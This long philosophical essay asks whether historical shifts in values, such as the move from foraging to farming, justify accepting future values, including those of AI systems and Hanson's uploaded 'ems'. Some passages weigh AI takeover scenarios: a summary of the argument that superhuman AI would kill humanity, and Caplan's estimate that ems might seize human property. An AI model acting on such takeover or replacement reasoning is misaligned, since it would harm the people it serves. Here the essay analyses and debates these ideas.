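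Aristotle also wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. We could show him a power loom. So we could remove both his factual premise and the practical need for slaves, and it's hard to see what would be left of his case. He is therefore about as favourable an example as Mowshowitz could choose.

There are two reasons for caution. The first is that Aristotle could have known about Pasion and heard what critics such as Alcidamas said, and he defended slavery anyway. He owned slaves himself, and he may have explained away the exceptions because it suited him. An ideal reasoner wouldn't do this, but an ideal reasoner would be rather different from Aristotle. The second is that even if he agreed that slavery was a mistake, he could still hold his first premise, that people who reason well should rule over people who reason badly, and so reject our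 belief in equality.

Other Greeks might have been easier to persuade. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams argues that most of them did not think slavery was just. They thought it was a terrible misfortune for the slave but necessary for civilised life, so they hardly asked whether it was fair. Someone with that view could welcome abolition without changing his values, once he learned that a society can manage without slaves. But if Williams is right, abolition is a weaker example of a change in values that past people would have accepted, because fewer of them held the opposing value than we tend to assume.

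### Filial duty

It is much less clear that reflection would bring agreement about what grown children owe their parents. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings by Confucius and his followers, a governor boasts of a man so upright that when his father stole a sheep, he testified against him. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that this is uprightness.

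Mowshowitz would presumably explain filial duty by its usefulness. Old people in farming societies depended on their children for food, so everyone was safer if children felt bound to provide it. On this view, a well-informed Confucian could worry less about filial duty now that many countries have pensions and hospitals. But Confucius had already rejected this way of thinking. He complained that people called a son filial just for feeding his parents, when people also feed their dogs and horses. He cared about reverence, which a pension can't provide.

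Confucius's followers also heard the argument that long mourning did practical harm. Custom required a son to mourn a dead parent into the third year, living on plain food and keeping away from ordinary business. The philosopher Mozi objected that this ruined people's health, kept them from their work and lowered the number of births. Zai Wo, a student of Confucius, proposed cutting the mourning to one year. Confucius asked whether he would feel comfortable eating good rice and wearing fine clothes so soon. Zai Wo said he would, and Confucius told him to go ahead. After Zai Wo left, Confucius called him unfeeling and remarked that every child spends its first three years in its parents' arms.

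Confucius and Zai Wo knew the same things about mourning and its burdens, but they disagreed about how a good son would feel. There is no factual mistake here like the one in Aristotle's argument, so although Confucius might be wrong, it is hard to think of anything we could tell him that would prove it to him.

China later came close to a natural experiment. In the 1910s and 1920s, scholars who had grown up with Confucian teaching and had also studied Western ideas debated whether to keep it. Wu Yu attacked filial duty in 1917 as the foundation of despotism, because it trained people to obey. Liang Shuming, in *Eastern and Western Cultures and Their Philosophies* (1921), defended Confucian family life and expected the rest of the world to move towards it. They wrote after foreign powers had humiliated China, in poor conditions for calm reflection. But both knew the old value from experience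 and a good deal about the alternative, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Hanson's list therefore includes some values that people might give up if they knew more and others that they might keep. People who sacrificed to Apollo for good harvests might stop once they understood the weather, but those who honoured their fathers because they thought fathers deserved it might listen to everything we had to say and still be appalled by how we live.

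### Can people see their own values as adaptations?

Morris would say that looking for past people's approval starts from a confusion. Early in his book he separates understanding a value, which means seeing how it looks to the people who hold it, from explaining it, which means saying from outside what caused it. He mainly wants to explain values, including his own. He writes that explaining his encounter with the old man on the donkey requires a general theory that covers both the man's remark and his own reaction to it. On his theory, the old man had farming values and Morris, then a student, had industrial ones, and neither was mistaken.

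In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply to Morris in the same volume, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes positive values, which a society actually holds, from real moral values, which people ought to hold. She objects that only an outsider can separate the two. The farmer thought wives should carry the sacks because that was the proper way for a husband and wife to travel, not because it suited an economy based on wheat. To hold a value is to take it for a real one, and values can hardly hold a society together unless people do so. So people can't see the values they live by as Morris does, as mere adaptations.

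Korsgaard (1992) had made a similar point about evolution much earlier, in *The Sources of Normativity*. Suppose biologists showed that people have a sense of duty because it helped the species to survive. Korsgaard grants that this might explain why a woman feels that she must risk her life for a stranger. But the woman wants to know whether she really must, and the explanation wouldn't settle that. It might even make her wish she could get rid of such feelings. Korsgaard doesn't object to natural histories of morality as such. In a lecture, Korsgaard (2010) speculates that moral motivation began when our ancestors turned their instincts for dominance on themselves.

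Morris rejects her distinction in his closing chapter. He thinks evolution gave all humans some broad values, such as fairness, love and loyalty, and that each society gives them a particular form. For example, foragers thought it fair to share meat, while farmers thought it fair for everyone to keep to their station. He sees nothing besides these broad values and their local forms that "real moral values" could refer to. He also tells a self-deprecating story in which the anthropologist Ernest Gellner asks an archaeologist why he is trying to be "a bad philosopher". The reviewer of Morris's book thinks he should have taken Gellner's question more seriously.

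Korsgaard may overstate how hard it is to live with an outside explanation. Most parents who learn that love for children evolved go on loving theirs. A reader of Overcoming Bias told Hanson something similar about values in general, that a person can know she would have had different values in another time or place and still apply her own to the distant future. He thought that unless there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's mind, there is nothing to get right or wrong here, any more than in deciding whether to eat a piece of cake. That attitude is coherent, but few people take it toward slavery. They think the slave owner was wrong, and don't regard that judgment as a matter of taste.

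Korsgaard also suggests that the farming era was an aberration. If so, the later move towards equality was a kind of recovery, and we would have good reason to approve of it. But the farming era can only be an aberration if there are real moral values, because otherwise farming societies had nothing to depart from.

The precedent argument has a problem whether Morris or Korsgaard is right. If Morris is right, the fact that we judge the results acceptable (premise 4) shows only that our values suit our society, as farmers' values suited theirs. Our approval could not show that the change was an improvement. If Korsgaard is right, our approval could be correct or mistaken, so defenders of the argument must defend each past change on its merits.

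## Does the precedent give us a reason to accept our descendants' values?

The five premises are that values changed greatly, competition drove the changes, people accepted them, we are content with the result, and the next change will be of the same kind. Even if all five are true, it doesn't follow that we should accept the next change. That conclusion requires a further premise connecting what happened to our ancestors with what we ought to do about our descendants, and how strong that premise must be depends on what "accept" means.

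A Catholic couple who think their young daughter may leave the Church could accept this in four senses.

- Expecting: they think she will probably leave.
- Tolerating: if she leaves, they won't punish her or try to force her back.
- Not preventing: they do nothing beforehand to make it less likely, such as sending her to a Catholic school.
- Approving: they think her new outlook is good, or at least no worse than theirs.

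Many parents would choose the Catholic school and still welcome home a daughter who left. Others might send their daughter to an ordinary school only because they couldn't afford the fees, which wouldn't mean they approved.

At least four arguments use past changes in values as a reason to accept our descendants' values. Even if they all worked, they would support different kinds of acceptance.

| Version | Reasoning | What it would support |
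|---|---|---|
| Consistency | We welcome the changes that made us, so we can't condemn the next ones | Approving |
| Fairness | Our ancestors let us choose our values, so we owe our descendants the same | Tolerating and not preventing |
| Futility | Nobody can stop or steer changes in values for long | Expecting |
| Growth | Preventing change costs more than strange values do | Not preventing |

### Consistency

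A woman can consistently be glad that slavery ended and horrified if it came back, because she judges both changes by the same values. Similarly, a passenger can be pleased that a train has brought her to Rome and still get off before it takes her somewhere she doesn't want to be.

To find an inconsistency, we need a rule that doesn't favour our own place in history. The obvious one is that people in every era should accept the values of those who come after them. Under this rule, the ancient Greeks should have accepted our values, and we should accept those of whoever comes next. Carlsmith asks whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek, and argues that their example can't support such a rule either way.

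If our ancestors would be glad of our values once they fully understood them, then preventing those values would have been a mistake by our ancestors' own standards. Their example would support accepting changes in our descendants' values that we would approve of if we fully understood them, but not changes that would still horrify us.

If our ancestors would not be glad about the world we made, even if they fully understood it, then by their own values they had a good reason to stop us. We may be relieved that they didn't. But if we followed their example, we would let our descendants create a world that would horrify us even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith questions why that would be good.

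The cases of slavery and filial duty suggest that real Greeks would probably have come to accept some modern values but not others. Carlsmith's dilemma therefore applies to each change in values separately.

Hanson could say that the Greeks would have been wrong to stop us because our values are better than theirs. But then the reason to accept a change is that it is an improvement, and he would have to show that the next change will be one too. That would be hard for him, because he thinks values change mostly through adaptation and very little through moral learning.

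The past gives us some reason for humility. Where people would have changed their minds about their descendants' values on reflection, their first reaction misled them, and ours may mislead us too. So we have reason to find out how a strange society looks to its own members before condemning it, as Hanson asks his readers to do in *The Age of Em*, though we might still condemn it afterward.

### Who is left to approve?

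The consistency version starts from our approval of the past changes, but we are the people left after those changes. In the hypothetical valley where farmers outbred foragers, if all the farmers and none of the foragers approve of farming values, and all the children agree with their parents, approval rises with the farmers' share of the population, from 20 to 80 per cent, without anyone changing their mind.

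Something like this may have happened in Denmark, where the foragers contributed very little ancestry to the farmers who followed. It can also happen to cultures whose members survive. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures were "crushed" into a few hundred national ones, and that a single elite culture then absorbed those. The great-grandchildren of a Breton peasant may be content with French values because French schools taught them nothing else. But some descendants of the losing side still object. Many Aboriginal Australians, for example, protest each year on the anniversary of the first British settlement.

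Survivorship can't explain every case of modern approval. A commenter on the same post points out that slavery lost acceptance without many people dying. Slave owners have living descendants, and nearly all of them reject slavery.

The record of past changes in values is also biased toward societies that survived them. The Shakers, a Christian sect, gave up sex and marriage in the eighteenth century. They had several thousand members in the United States before the Civil War and now have only a handful. Other groups must have adopted values that ruined them and disappeared without leaving any record. If we look only at societies that survived their changes in values, we will overestimate how safe such changes are.

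### Fairness

Lantz recounts a conversation in which Grace asks Hanson whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget everything we care about. Hanson doubts that this would be feasible or fair. He says we raise children to be like us, but we also let them choose some things. He imagines people in 1960 trying to decide forever what computers could be like, or thinking for twenty years before building any. Grace answers that the people of 1960 did build the computers they wanted.

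If we owe our descendants freedom because our ancestors gave it to us, it matters whether our ancestors meant to. If they wanted to control our values and only lacked the means, they didn't give us that freedom.

Many of our ancestors tried to control what later people would value. In the *Laws*, Plato praised Egypt for keeping its art unchanged for what he believed was ten thousand years. He also wanted to stop children from changing their games, because he thought children who did so would grow up wanting different laws. Japan's rulers banned Christianity in the early seventeenth century and later made families register with Buddhist temples to prove they weren't Christians. The ban lasted more than two hundred years. These attempts mostly failed in the end, though Carlsmith wonders how far the Greeks succeeded in making us similar to them.

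Hanson's own explanation of the past also counts against the fairness version. He told Mowshowitz that we are here because our ancestors didn't know how strange things would get and didn't coordinate to prevent it. People who don't see a change coming can't have decided to allow it. They are more like the parents who couldn't afford the school fees than parents who wanted their daughter to make up her own mind.

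But a fairness argument doesn't have to depend on what our ancestors did. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated that laws ought to lapse after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who had agreed to them would be dead. If Jefferson was right that no generation may bind the next, he would have been right even if every earlier generation had bound its successor, so the precedent adds nothing to an argument like his.

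Jefferson's principle protects people once they exist, but it offers less guidance on influencing what sort of people will exist. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to a different button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Sally would have been furious, but nobody has brainwashed her, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about anyone having so much control over future values, and thinks people who worry about AI should too.

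Fairness is therefore a good reason to tolerate our descendants and to let them revise what we leave them. It is a weaker reason to avoid influencing them beforehand, since every parent influences their children. Hanson also seems to accept that fairness has limits. Mowshowitz asked him how badly an heir would have to behave before Hanson wished the heir had never been born. Hanson said he would wish we had never built AI if he preferred a future in which humans lived on for some years and then died out. He finds such judgments very hard to make, but says he'd be disappointed if our successors filled the universe with something vast and uniform.

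### Futility

Grace also asked about delaying change to gain more control over future values, and Hanson thought this was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. Garfinkel gives the best historical support for this view. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow, or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or random drift is substantial, though he allows exceptions, such as the early Christians.

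If nobody can control how values change, we should expect our descendants to have strange values, but that gives us no reason to approve of them, just as expecting to die gives us no reason to approve of death. It might be sensible to stop trying to prevent the change, but only if trying would achieve nothing, and Hanson gives reasons to doubt that it would be futile.

In the conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson explains that some early choices last because many different arrangements are stable. Cities stay where their founders put them, and people go on using old computer languages because others use them. He expects our descendants to keep some of our legacies in the same way. Mowshowitz replies that this is a strong argument for working out which legacies we care about and trying to lock them in. Hanson answers that locking things in too early can hold back improvements elsewhere. He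 may be right, but lock-in could still work despite that drawback.

The future may also be easier to control than the past was. Garfinkel suggests that humanity could have a rare opportunity to coordinate and lock some things in. He adds that missing it would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than the one that would have happened anyway. A commenter replied that AI may take control one way or another, so this would be our first and last chance to shape the future.

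Hanson worries that people will coordinate worldwide to prevent strange futures, and that they will succeed. So his main objection to control seems to be that it would do too much harm, not that it is impossible.

### Growth

Hanson told Grace that our civilisation faces a choice between becoming "loud" and staying "quiet". If it becomes loud, it sends colonists to other stars, after which nobody can coordinate what everyone does, and our descendants fill the nearest million galaxies and become very weird. A quiet civilisation stays in the solar system to keep its descendants much like us, and slowly decays there. Hanson prefers the loud future, even though its inhabitants would have very different values from ours.

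He had made a similar argument in 2021 in *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias. A civilisation that wanted to hold its values fixed would need a strong government over all its members, and this would last only until it met expanding aliens. He thought the civilisation would also risk slow decay, keeping its old values while it lost influence. He concluded that holding values fixed wasn't worth it.

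The strength of this argument depends on how much of what we care about would survive in the loud future. Suppose a loud civilisation would have a million times as many people as a quiet one, and on reflection we would value each of their lives a thousandth as much as a life in the quiet one. The loud future would still be a thousand times better. But if we would see no value in their lives, the larger population would be worth nothing, and if they were miserable, having more of them would make things worse.

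The past may help us estimate this. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, or on those of most other past human civilisations. If he is right, changes as large as those in the past would leave us with a good deal to value, and the growth version looks strong for changes of that size. But he attributes this to features of biological humans, so he doesn't extend the same confidence to AI.

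Hanson's choice between loud and quiet also leaves out intermediate options. Carlsmith points out that we can try to avoid a worthless future without fixing our present values in detail, since we would want to leave room for moral progress. The research organisation Forethought has published an argument that building AIs that consider moral arguments, and sometimes change their priorities because of them, would be much better than locking in current values or accepting whatever mix of humans and AIs happens to emerge. Lantz suggests that people who fear AI are mainly worried about catastrophes that a civilisation can't get out of. He compares these to rocks in front of a canoe, which the paddlers can steer around without deciding where the river should end.

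Hanson would answer that even modest steering on this scale needs some form of global government, with which we have little experience and which he considers extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz broadly agrees about the danger but would accept it to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good. They disagree about which risk is greater, and the history of foragers and farmers doesn't settle that question because it includes no world government.

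### How abstractly should we state our values?

Hanson's most interesting reply to his critics is that they can't say exactly what they want to preserve. Someone might love a particular song but not mind if people forget it, as long as they still listen to hip hop. She might not mind if hip hop disappears, as long as there is still music. Perhaps she could even do without music if people had something like it that was difficult, impressive and pleasurable. Hanson is bothered that there is no principle for deciding where to stop. Without one, she can't say which changes would destroy what she values.

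Grace answers that whatever you value, you have a reason to preserve it. Hanson thinks people often don't know what they value. We infer what someone wants from her choices, which gives fairly sharp answers only about options close to those she has faced. Hanson says he doesn't have strong feelings about more distant options. He also thinks people don't know which of their goals are fundamental. Someone may not be able to tell whether she wants to make money so that others will like her, or the other way around.

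This is a good reason not to insist on details. It would be odd, for example, to stop our descendants from giving up the string quartet. But people can recognise clear cases without knowing exactly where the boundary is. They can tell that a bare floor has no heap of sand on it, even though nobody can say how many grains make a heap. In Grace's example, nobody experiences anything and a number in a ledger keeps going up. That world has no song, no hip hop, no music and nobody to enjoy anything like music, so it fails at every level.

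The reply also creates a problem for the precedent argument. If there is no right level of abstraction, it is hard to say how much values changed in the past. Farmers who revered a king and citizens who vote for a president have very different values when described in detail, but in abstract terms both support whoever they think will keep order and treat them fairly. A defender of the precedent can't use the detailed description to show that past changes were huge and then switch to the abstract one to show that we have little to lose.

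Hanson also offers the reassurance that laughter, love and law exist because they are useful, so we should expect our descendants to have some version of them. Critics often reply that they want the human versions, which may be too much to ask. But if Hanson is right, this shows only that the coming change will be smaller than people fear. Someone who relies on this reassurance doesn't need to argue that we should accept very large changes.

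### Does the same reasoning condemn our children?

Hanson made the comparison with human descendants again in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. His review on Overcoming Bias, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, reduces their case to roughly these steps.

1. Knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like sucralose, or sex with contraception.
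2. So we can't predict what the AIs we start today will want once they are powerful enough to kill us.
3. Most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us.
4. Minds that feel joy, or have value of any kind, are rare, so training is unlikely to produce them.

Hanson objects that this argument would also apply to our human descendants. Selection and training shape them too, and they will one day be more numerous and powerful than we are. If the argument worked, we couldn't predict what they would want either, so we should expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker than themselves. We would then have to prevent any descendants who differed from us.

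It matters how much descendants differ from their ancestors. A forager's farming descendants had the same kind of brain and body as she did, and they grew up in families. We have good evidence about what creatures like that tend to want, and much less about what a mind with a different origin would want. An unsigned comment under the review makes a related point about car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to the blueprint would break one, but engineers can change the design without breaking it if they choose their changes carefully.

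Hanson had already heard versions of the answer about degree. Some people told him that AI might change faster than other descendants would. He replies that human culture should also change quickly, and that it's unclear why clock time should matter more than how much the creatures involved experience. Others told him that humans are less pliable than AIs. He thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes humans quite pliable. In a note added the next day, he writes that he suspects Yudkowsky and Soares think culture is minor compared with DNA. This is probably the crux, because if our shared biology is the main thing keeping human values recognisable, past changes were safe in a way that a change of biology might not be.

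His objection works against anyone who claims that training tells us nothing about what a mind will want later, but not against the claim that it tells us less as the mind gets stranger. Hanson comes close to admitting that degree matters in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he counts anything you cause to behave like you as your descendant. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they technically count. But he says they usually aren't very valuable descendants, because they share so few features with you.

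### Hanson's warnings about cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has argued that some changes in values should frighten us. In an interview that year on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he sorts cultural changes by cause. Some are responses that evolved long ago, such as behaving differently when we become rich. Others happen because some cultures work better than their rivals and win. He calls everything else drift, and says we have no particular reason to think it helps a culture survive.

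Hanson says peasant cultures often went wrong too, but hunger, plague and invasion wiped out those that made many mistakes. Today there are far fewer cultures, they are rich enough to survive their mistakes, and activists change core values quickly. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which summarizes his thesis, treats falling birth rates as the most obvious symptom of drift and lists loneliness and drug addiction as possible ones. Hanson expects the world's population to fall and innovation to stop. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that we have a little over half a century's worth of progress left at past rates.

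In the interview he rejects the idea that we might as well carry on, since the world has always been changing and things have worked out. He objects that the recent rate of change has so little precedent. The idea he rejects is very close to the precedent argument.

He goes further in a later Overcoming Bias post, writing that until the last few centuries people mostly changed how they pursued their values, and the values themselves changed much less. This is hard to reconcile with his claim to Grace that values have changed a great deal on almost any topic one could name. He may mean that values changed slowly within any one lifetime, but that the changes added up over thousands of years. If so, the farming era is a precedent only for large changes that were subject to selection over a long time. The only examples of large changes within a lifetime or two are the recent ones, which he distrusts.

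So perhaps Hanson accepts only adaptive change, meaning change that helps a group last. He says in the same post that change can be good when we "sufficiently vet each change", and The Trajectory's interview with him, *Robin Hanson*, is subtitled "A Successor Must be Adaptive". But in his post on digital minds he says we should accept changes in their values, as long as these are roughly as large as the changes humans would have gone through without them. On his own theory, humans left to themselves would drift, so he would accept a good deal of drift. He adds that if digital minds could fix drift, that would be a reason to prefer them.

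These statements fit together if he treats survival as a minimum requirement. According to a reply to one of his critics in the comments on Overcoming Bias, a lineage that dies out can't achieve any of its other goals, so adaptive behaviour has to come first. Someone who believes this could oppose values that lead to extinction and be relaxed about most others. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the precedent, because whether people later came to like a change has no bearing on whether it helped them survive.

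It is also unclear whether we should count the survival of values or of the people who hold them. On Memetics (2024), a blog post replying to Hanson, argues that "drift" is the wrong word because in biology it means change without selection, and ideas are under strong selection. People once got many of their ideas from their families. Now they get most of them from strangers, so a value can spread widely even if the people who hold it have no children and die out.

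The same ambiguity affects Hanson's hopes for AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people may let capitalism control the world of AIs more fully than they let it control their own, and that this might make cultural evolution strong enough to end drift. A commenter asks why we would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut us out. If "adaptive" just means good at lasting, accepting adaptive change means accepting whoever wins, even if they care little about what we value.

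### If recent liberal values are drift

Most people are content with past changes in values largely because of recent ones, such as the end of slavery, equality for women and more sexual freedom. Hanson's thesis gives reason to be suspicious of some of these. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes a long movement within the most successful societies towards less suffering, looser norms and more honesty about feelings. He says he has previously described this movement both as a drift from farmer to forager values and as a drift towards "natural human laziness, selfishness, and myopia".

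The argument from precedent requires past changes in values that were both produced by competition and acceptable to us. If Hanson is right, the two seldom go together. Farming values underwent selection for thousands of years, but they include reverence for rank and strict control of women, which few people in rich democracies now want back. The recent values those people welcome have undergone hardly any selection.

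His own evidence leaves some exceptions. In the same post he lists 16 possible causes of modern changes in values and reports polls on which mattered most. Atheism came first with 100 points and confidence in reason second with 85. The belief that traditional values no longer helped societies win scored 82. He thinks much of the world copied what it took to be the winners' habits, which is a kind of selection. However, the polls measure only what the respondents believed, and the answers he got from six language models differed from theirs a good deal.

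Hanson's thesis may also count against fewer values than it seems to. A commenter on Overcoming Bias says that Hanson calls particular liberal values maladaptive only where they reduce fertility. Abolishing slavery didn't obviously reduce it, so he can still welcome abolition. Under the definition of drift he gave in 2024, a return to forager values might not count if people evolved to respond to wealth that way. The return could still be harmful, since a response that suited a forager band in a good season might not suit a country that stays rich for centuries.

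Hanson's theory of drift also runs into Carlsmith's dilemma. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, asks from whose point of view drift is bad. If the Amish have more children and replace modern liberals, then selection is working as it should, and Hanson's regret about lost liberty and innovation is that of someone inside the losing culture. Hanson replied that this was the idea, since we value things about our culture that would disappear with it. He added that people in the Roman Empire who liked its culture should have wanted to keep it from falling and being replaced by a Christian one.

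His claim is striking because the spread of Christianity is a large past change in values that many people now welcome. If pagan Romans had good reason to resist it, later approval of a change doesn't show that the people who held the old values should have accepted it. Foragers might have had equally good reason to resist farming, and we might have good reason to resist whatever comes next.

Hanson himself now wants to resist some changes in values. In his 2026 post on Overcoming Bias about forager values, he proposes that large political communities commit to sacred goals that a collapse of civilisation would defeat, or that smaller ones aim directly at their own long-term survival. Both are attempts to shape what later generations value. He told Mowshowitz that we have only limited control over future change and must be careful where we use it, and he might say that he is using it for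 survival. His critics would use it to prevent a future that contains nothing they care about.

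## Does the precedent extend to uploaded minds?

Premise 5 of the precedent argument is that the coming change is of the same kind as those that farming and industry brought. Hanson's em scenario is detailed enough to test this premise, though it is still far from reality. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) presents the largest brain map so far, which is of a male fruit fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault stresses in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

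### The em economy

Hanson expects wages to fall almost to subsistence because firms could copy ems easily. For an em, subsistence means the cost of computing, energy and cooling. Most ems would work hard for at least half their waking hours. They would mainly do office jobs, in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, cold or dirt.

Hanson expects most ems, out of billions or even trillions, to be copies of about a thousand humans, because firms that can copy anyone have little reason to copy any but the best. He calls all the copies of one human a clan. Clans would advise their members, invest in the firms that employ them and be legally responsible for what they do.

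A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it could experience a century in about five weeks. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something stranger followed, but would feel like millennia to the ems.

At any moment, most ems would be what Hanson calls spurs, copies that do a task for a few hours and then end, or retire to a much slower speed. Suppose an em lawyer has three contracts to read. She agrees to split, and three copies each remember agreeing a moment ago. Each reads one contract, writes a note and ends. Hanson thinks ems would see this less as dying than as choosing not to remember an afternoon. He expects ems to be more grateful to exist than we are, since most would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for.

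### Which values would ems have?

Hanson expects ems to be more work-centred, religious and law-abiding than we are, more often married, and less interested in sex. Their society would be less democratic, with sharper class divisions. Most of this resembles farmer values, though he thinks ems could do without some of them, such as the love of land.

In his review of Morris on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson expects uploaded minds, or "ems", to return to more farmer-like values. He attributes this partly to poverty, which should reverse the effects of industrial wealth, and partly to competition. Ems would run fast enough to fit many generations into a short time, so selection would have plenty of variation to work on.

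The argument from poverty is the weaker of the two. On Hanson's theory, people drop farmer values when they stop fearing things like hunger and violence. But his ems never go hungry, fall ill or feel cold, and he adds that poverty would bring little shame when nearly everyone was poor. An em who can't pay for hardware faces the end of its existence, but Hanson expects ems to fear the death of a single copy much less than we fear death. If people's values depend on how safe and comfortable they feel, ems on subsistence wages might go on behaving like rich people.

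In an older post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also suggested that low incomes would help ems enforce norms through fear, as farmers did. A commenter doubted his idea that religious ems would accept deletion more readily, arguing that they might be terrified of damnation. The prediction that ems would work hard is safer because it relies only on selection, as firms would copy people who already liked to work.

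### The case for treating ems like earlier descendants

A newly made em has the memories, friendships and opinions of the person it was copied from. If that person thinks divorce is acceptable and kings are absurd, so does the em. No past generation began so close to the one before it, since farmers' children had to learn everything from their parents and neighbours.

Hanson expects almost all ems to stay close to the range of human personalities. They would also inherit human plasticity. If that plasticity let the descendants of foragers become peasants and then accountants, it could also let accountants become ems.

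Em working hours would also have a historical precedent. Someone who works half of a sixteen-hour waking day works 56 hours a week. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Ems might work more than this minimum, but their week could still resemble a Victorian worker's.

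An office worker might recognise more of an em's day than of a !Kung hunter's, since she and the em both have managers, deadlines and colleagues. In the online discussion where Garfinkel gave his view of history, another participant said that early humans, modern humans and even Hanson's ems don't differ very much in their values on some more absolute scale. If so, the gap between us and the early ems may be smaller than gaps that people have already crossed. But the change might still happen differently from earlier ones.

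### Choosing people instead of raising them

A farming society had to raise each new generation to accept its values, but an em economy could look for the few adults who already held suitable values and copy them. A simple calculation shows how much this selective copying alone could change the population's values.

Suppose that productivity follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, across the world's eight billion people. Suppose that devotion to work does too, and that the two have a correlation of 0.3. Firms then copy the thousand most productive people, who are one in eight million, or a share p of 0.000000125. On the bell curve, the cut-off x for that share lies about 5.16 standard deviations above the average. The average productivity of everyone beyond the cut-off, which geneticists call the selection intensity, is

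i = φ(x) / p ≈ 5.3 standard deviations

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at the cut-off. The average devotion to work among the chosen thousand is then

0.3 × 5.3 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

above the human average. This means that the average em, if every clan were the same size, would be more devoted to work than about 95 per cent of humanity, though nobody had changed their mind. In the terms of the Price equation, the whole change is replacement.

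The result varies with the correlation and with how many people firms can choose from.

| People to choose from | Correlation with productivity | Shift in the value | Share of humanity below the average em |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 8 billion | 0.3 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 2.7 | over 99% |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 84% |

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, but it isn't absurdly high. *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Murray Barrick and Michael Mount, 1991) estimated a correlation of about 0.22 between conscientiousness and job performance, which would give a shift of 1.2. The bell curve is a bolder assumption, because nobody knows whether it holds so far from the average. Firms would also make mistakes about who was best, and many of the best people would refuse to be scanned. All of this would probably make the real shift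 smaller.

Some variety would also survive. With a correlation of 0.3, about fifty of the thousand would be less devoted to work than the average human. But their clans might not last, because firms would keep choosing whom to copy after the first round.

Farming also spread partly through replacement, as in Denmark, but it took centuries and the farmers' children still had to be raised. In an em economy, a firm could replace a whole workforce overnight. Much of the change could then happen without anyone adopting a new value, so the precedent is weaker for premise 3, that people accepted the change.

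### Would firms choose the docile?

Caplan argued on Econlib that firms would mostly copy "robot-like" humans, whom he describes as humble workaholics content to serve their employers. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like this. Both agree that competition would favour whichever mixture of people, training and mental adjustments produced the most, but they disagree about which people that would include.

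To find out how much this mattered, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan picked 23 quotations and concluded that Hanson was about 80 per cent wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan really disputed 12 of the 19 claims he had understood and felt able to judge, and half of those disputes arose because he expected ems to be so docile.

In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson had also listed forecasts that he thought would hold whatever the ems' personalities, on such things as low wages, the size of cities, the length of careers and the use of short-lived copies. None of them is about values. So even if Caplan is wrong about most of the book, his objection could still defeat the part that the precedent argument needs, because we can't say what ems would value without knowing whom firms would copy.

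Hanson has the better evidence about who is productive now. He expects uploaded minds to have the kind of ability and focus found in heads of state and Olympic medallists, who are seldom humble. But these people work for themselves, or for employers they could leave. A firm that needed a million copies of an uploaded mind to read contracts might care more about whether the copies would keep working.

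### Pace

The first foragers to plant seeds died thousands of years before the first grain-based states. By contrast, the first human emulation is likely in the next few decades, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Many people now living might therefore see the em era from beginning to end. If a parliament of ordinary humans debated a new law for a month, typical ems would experience about eighty years in that time.

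This makes it harder to treat the change as a matter for later generations. People with industrial values would live beside ems who might reject those values, and would depend on those ems to respect the law. Hanson hopes that ordinary humans would live comfortably on their investments, like retired people today. Caplan answers that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40 per cent.

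Caplan's figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted thirty subjective years, there would be about 33 a year, which lowers the chance to 15 per cent. That is still alarming, although the 0.5 per cent is only Caplan's guess. Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope" and not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the first year or two. In his Econlib rejoinder (2016), Caplan asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

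Nobody lived in both a forager band and the kingdom that eventually replaced it, but the change to ems would be fast enough for the surviving humans and many of the ems to remember life before it. Their opinion of the change would therefore be better informed than a farmer's opinion of foraging, though the ems would still be an unrepresentative group.

### Exit

People adopt new values willingly only if they have a tolerable alternative. For a long time, the first farmers could return to foraging, and a Manchester cotton worker could at least try another mill. An em needs someone to pay for its hardware as long as it exists, so losing its livelihood is more dangerous than it was for either of them.

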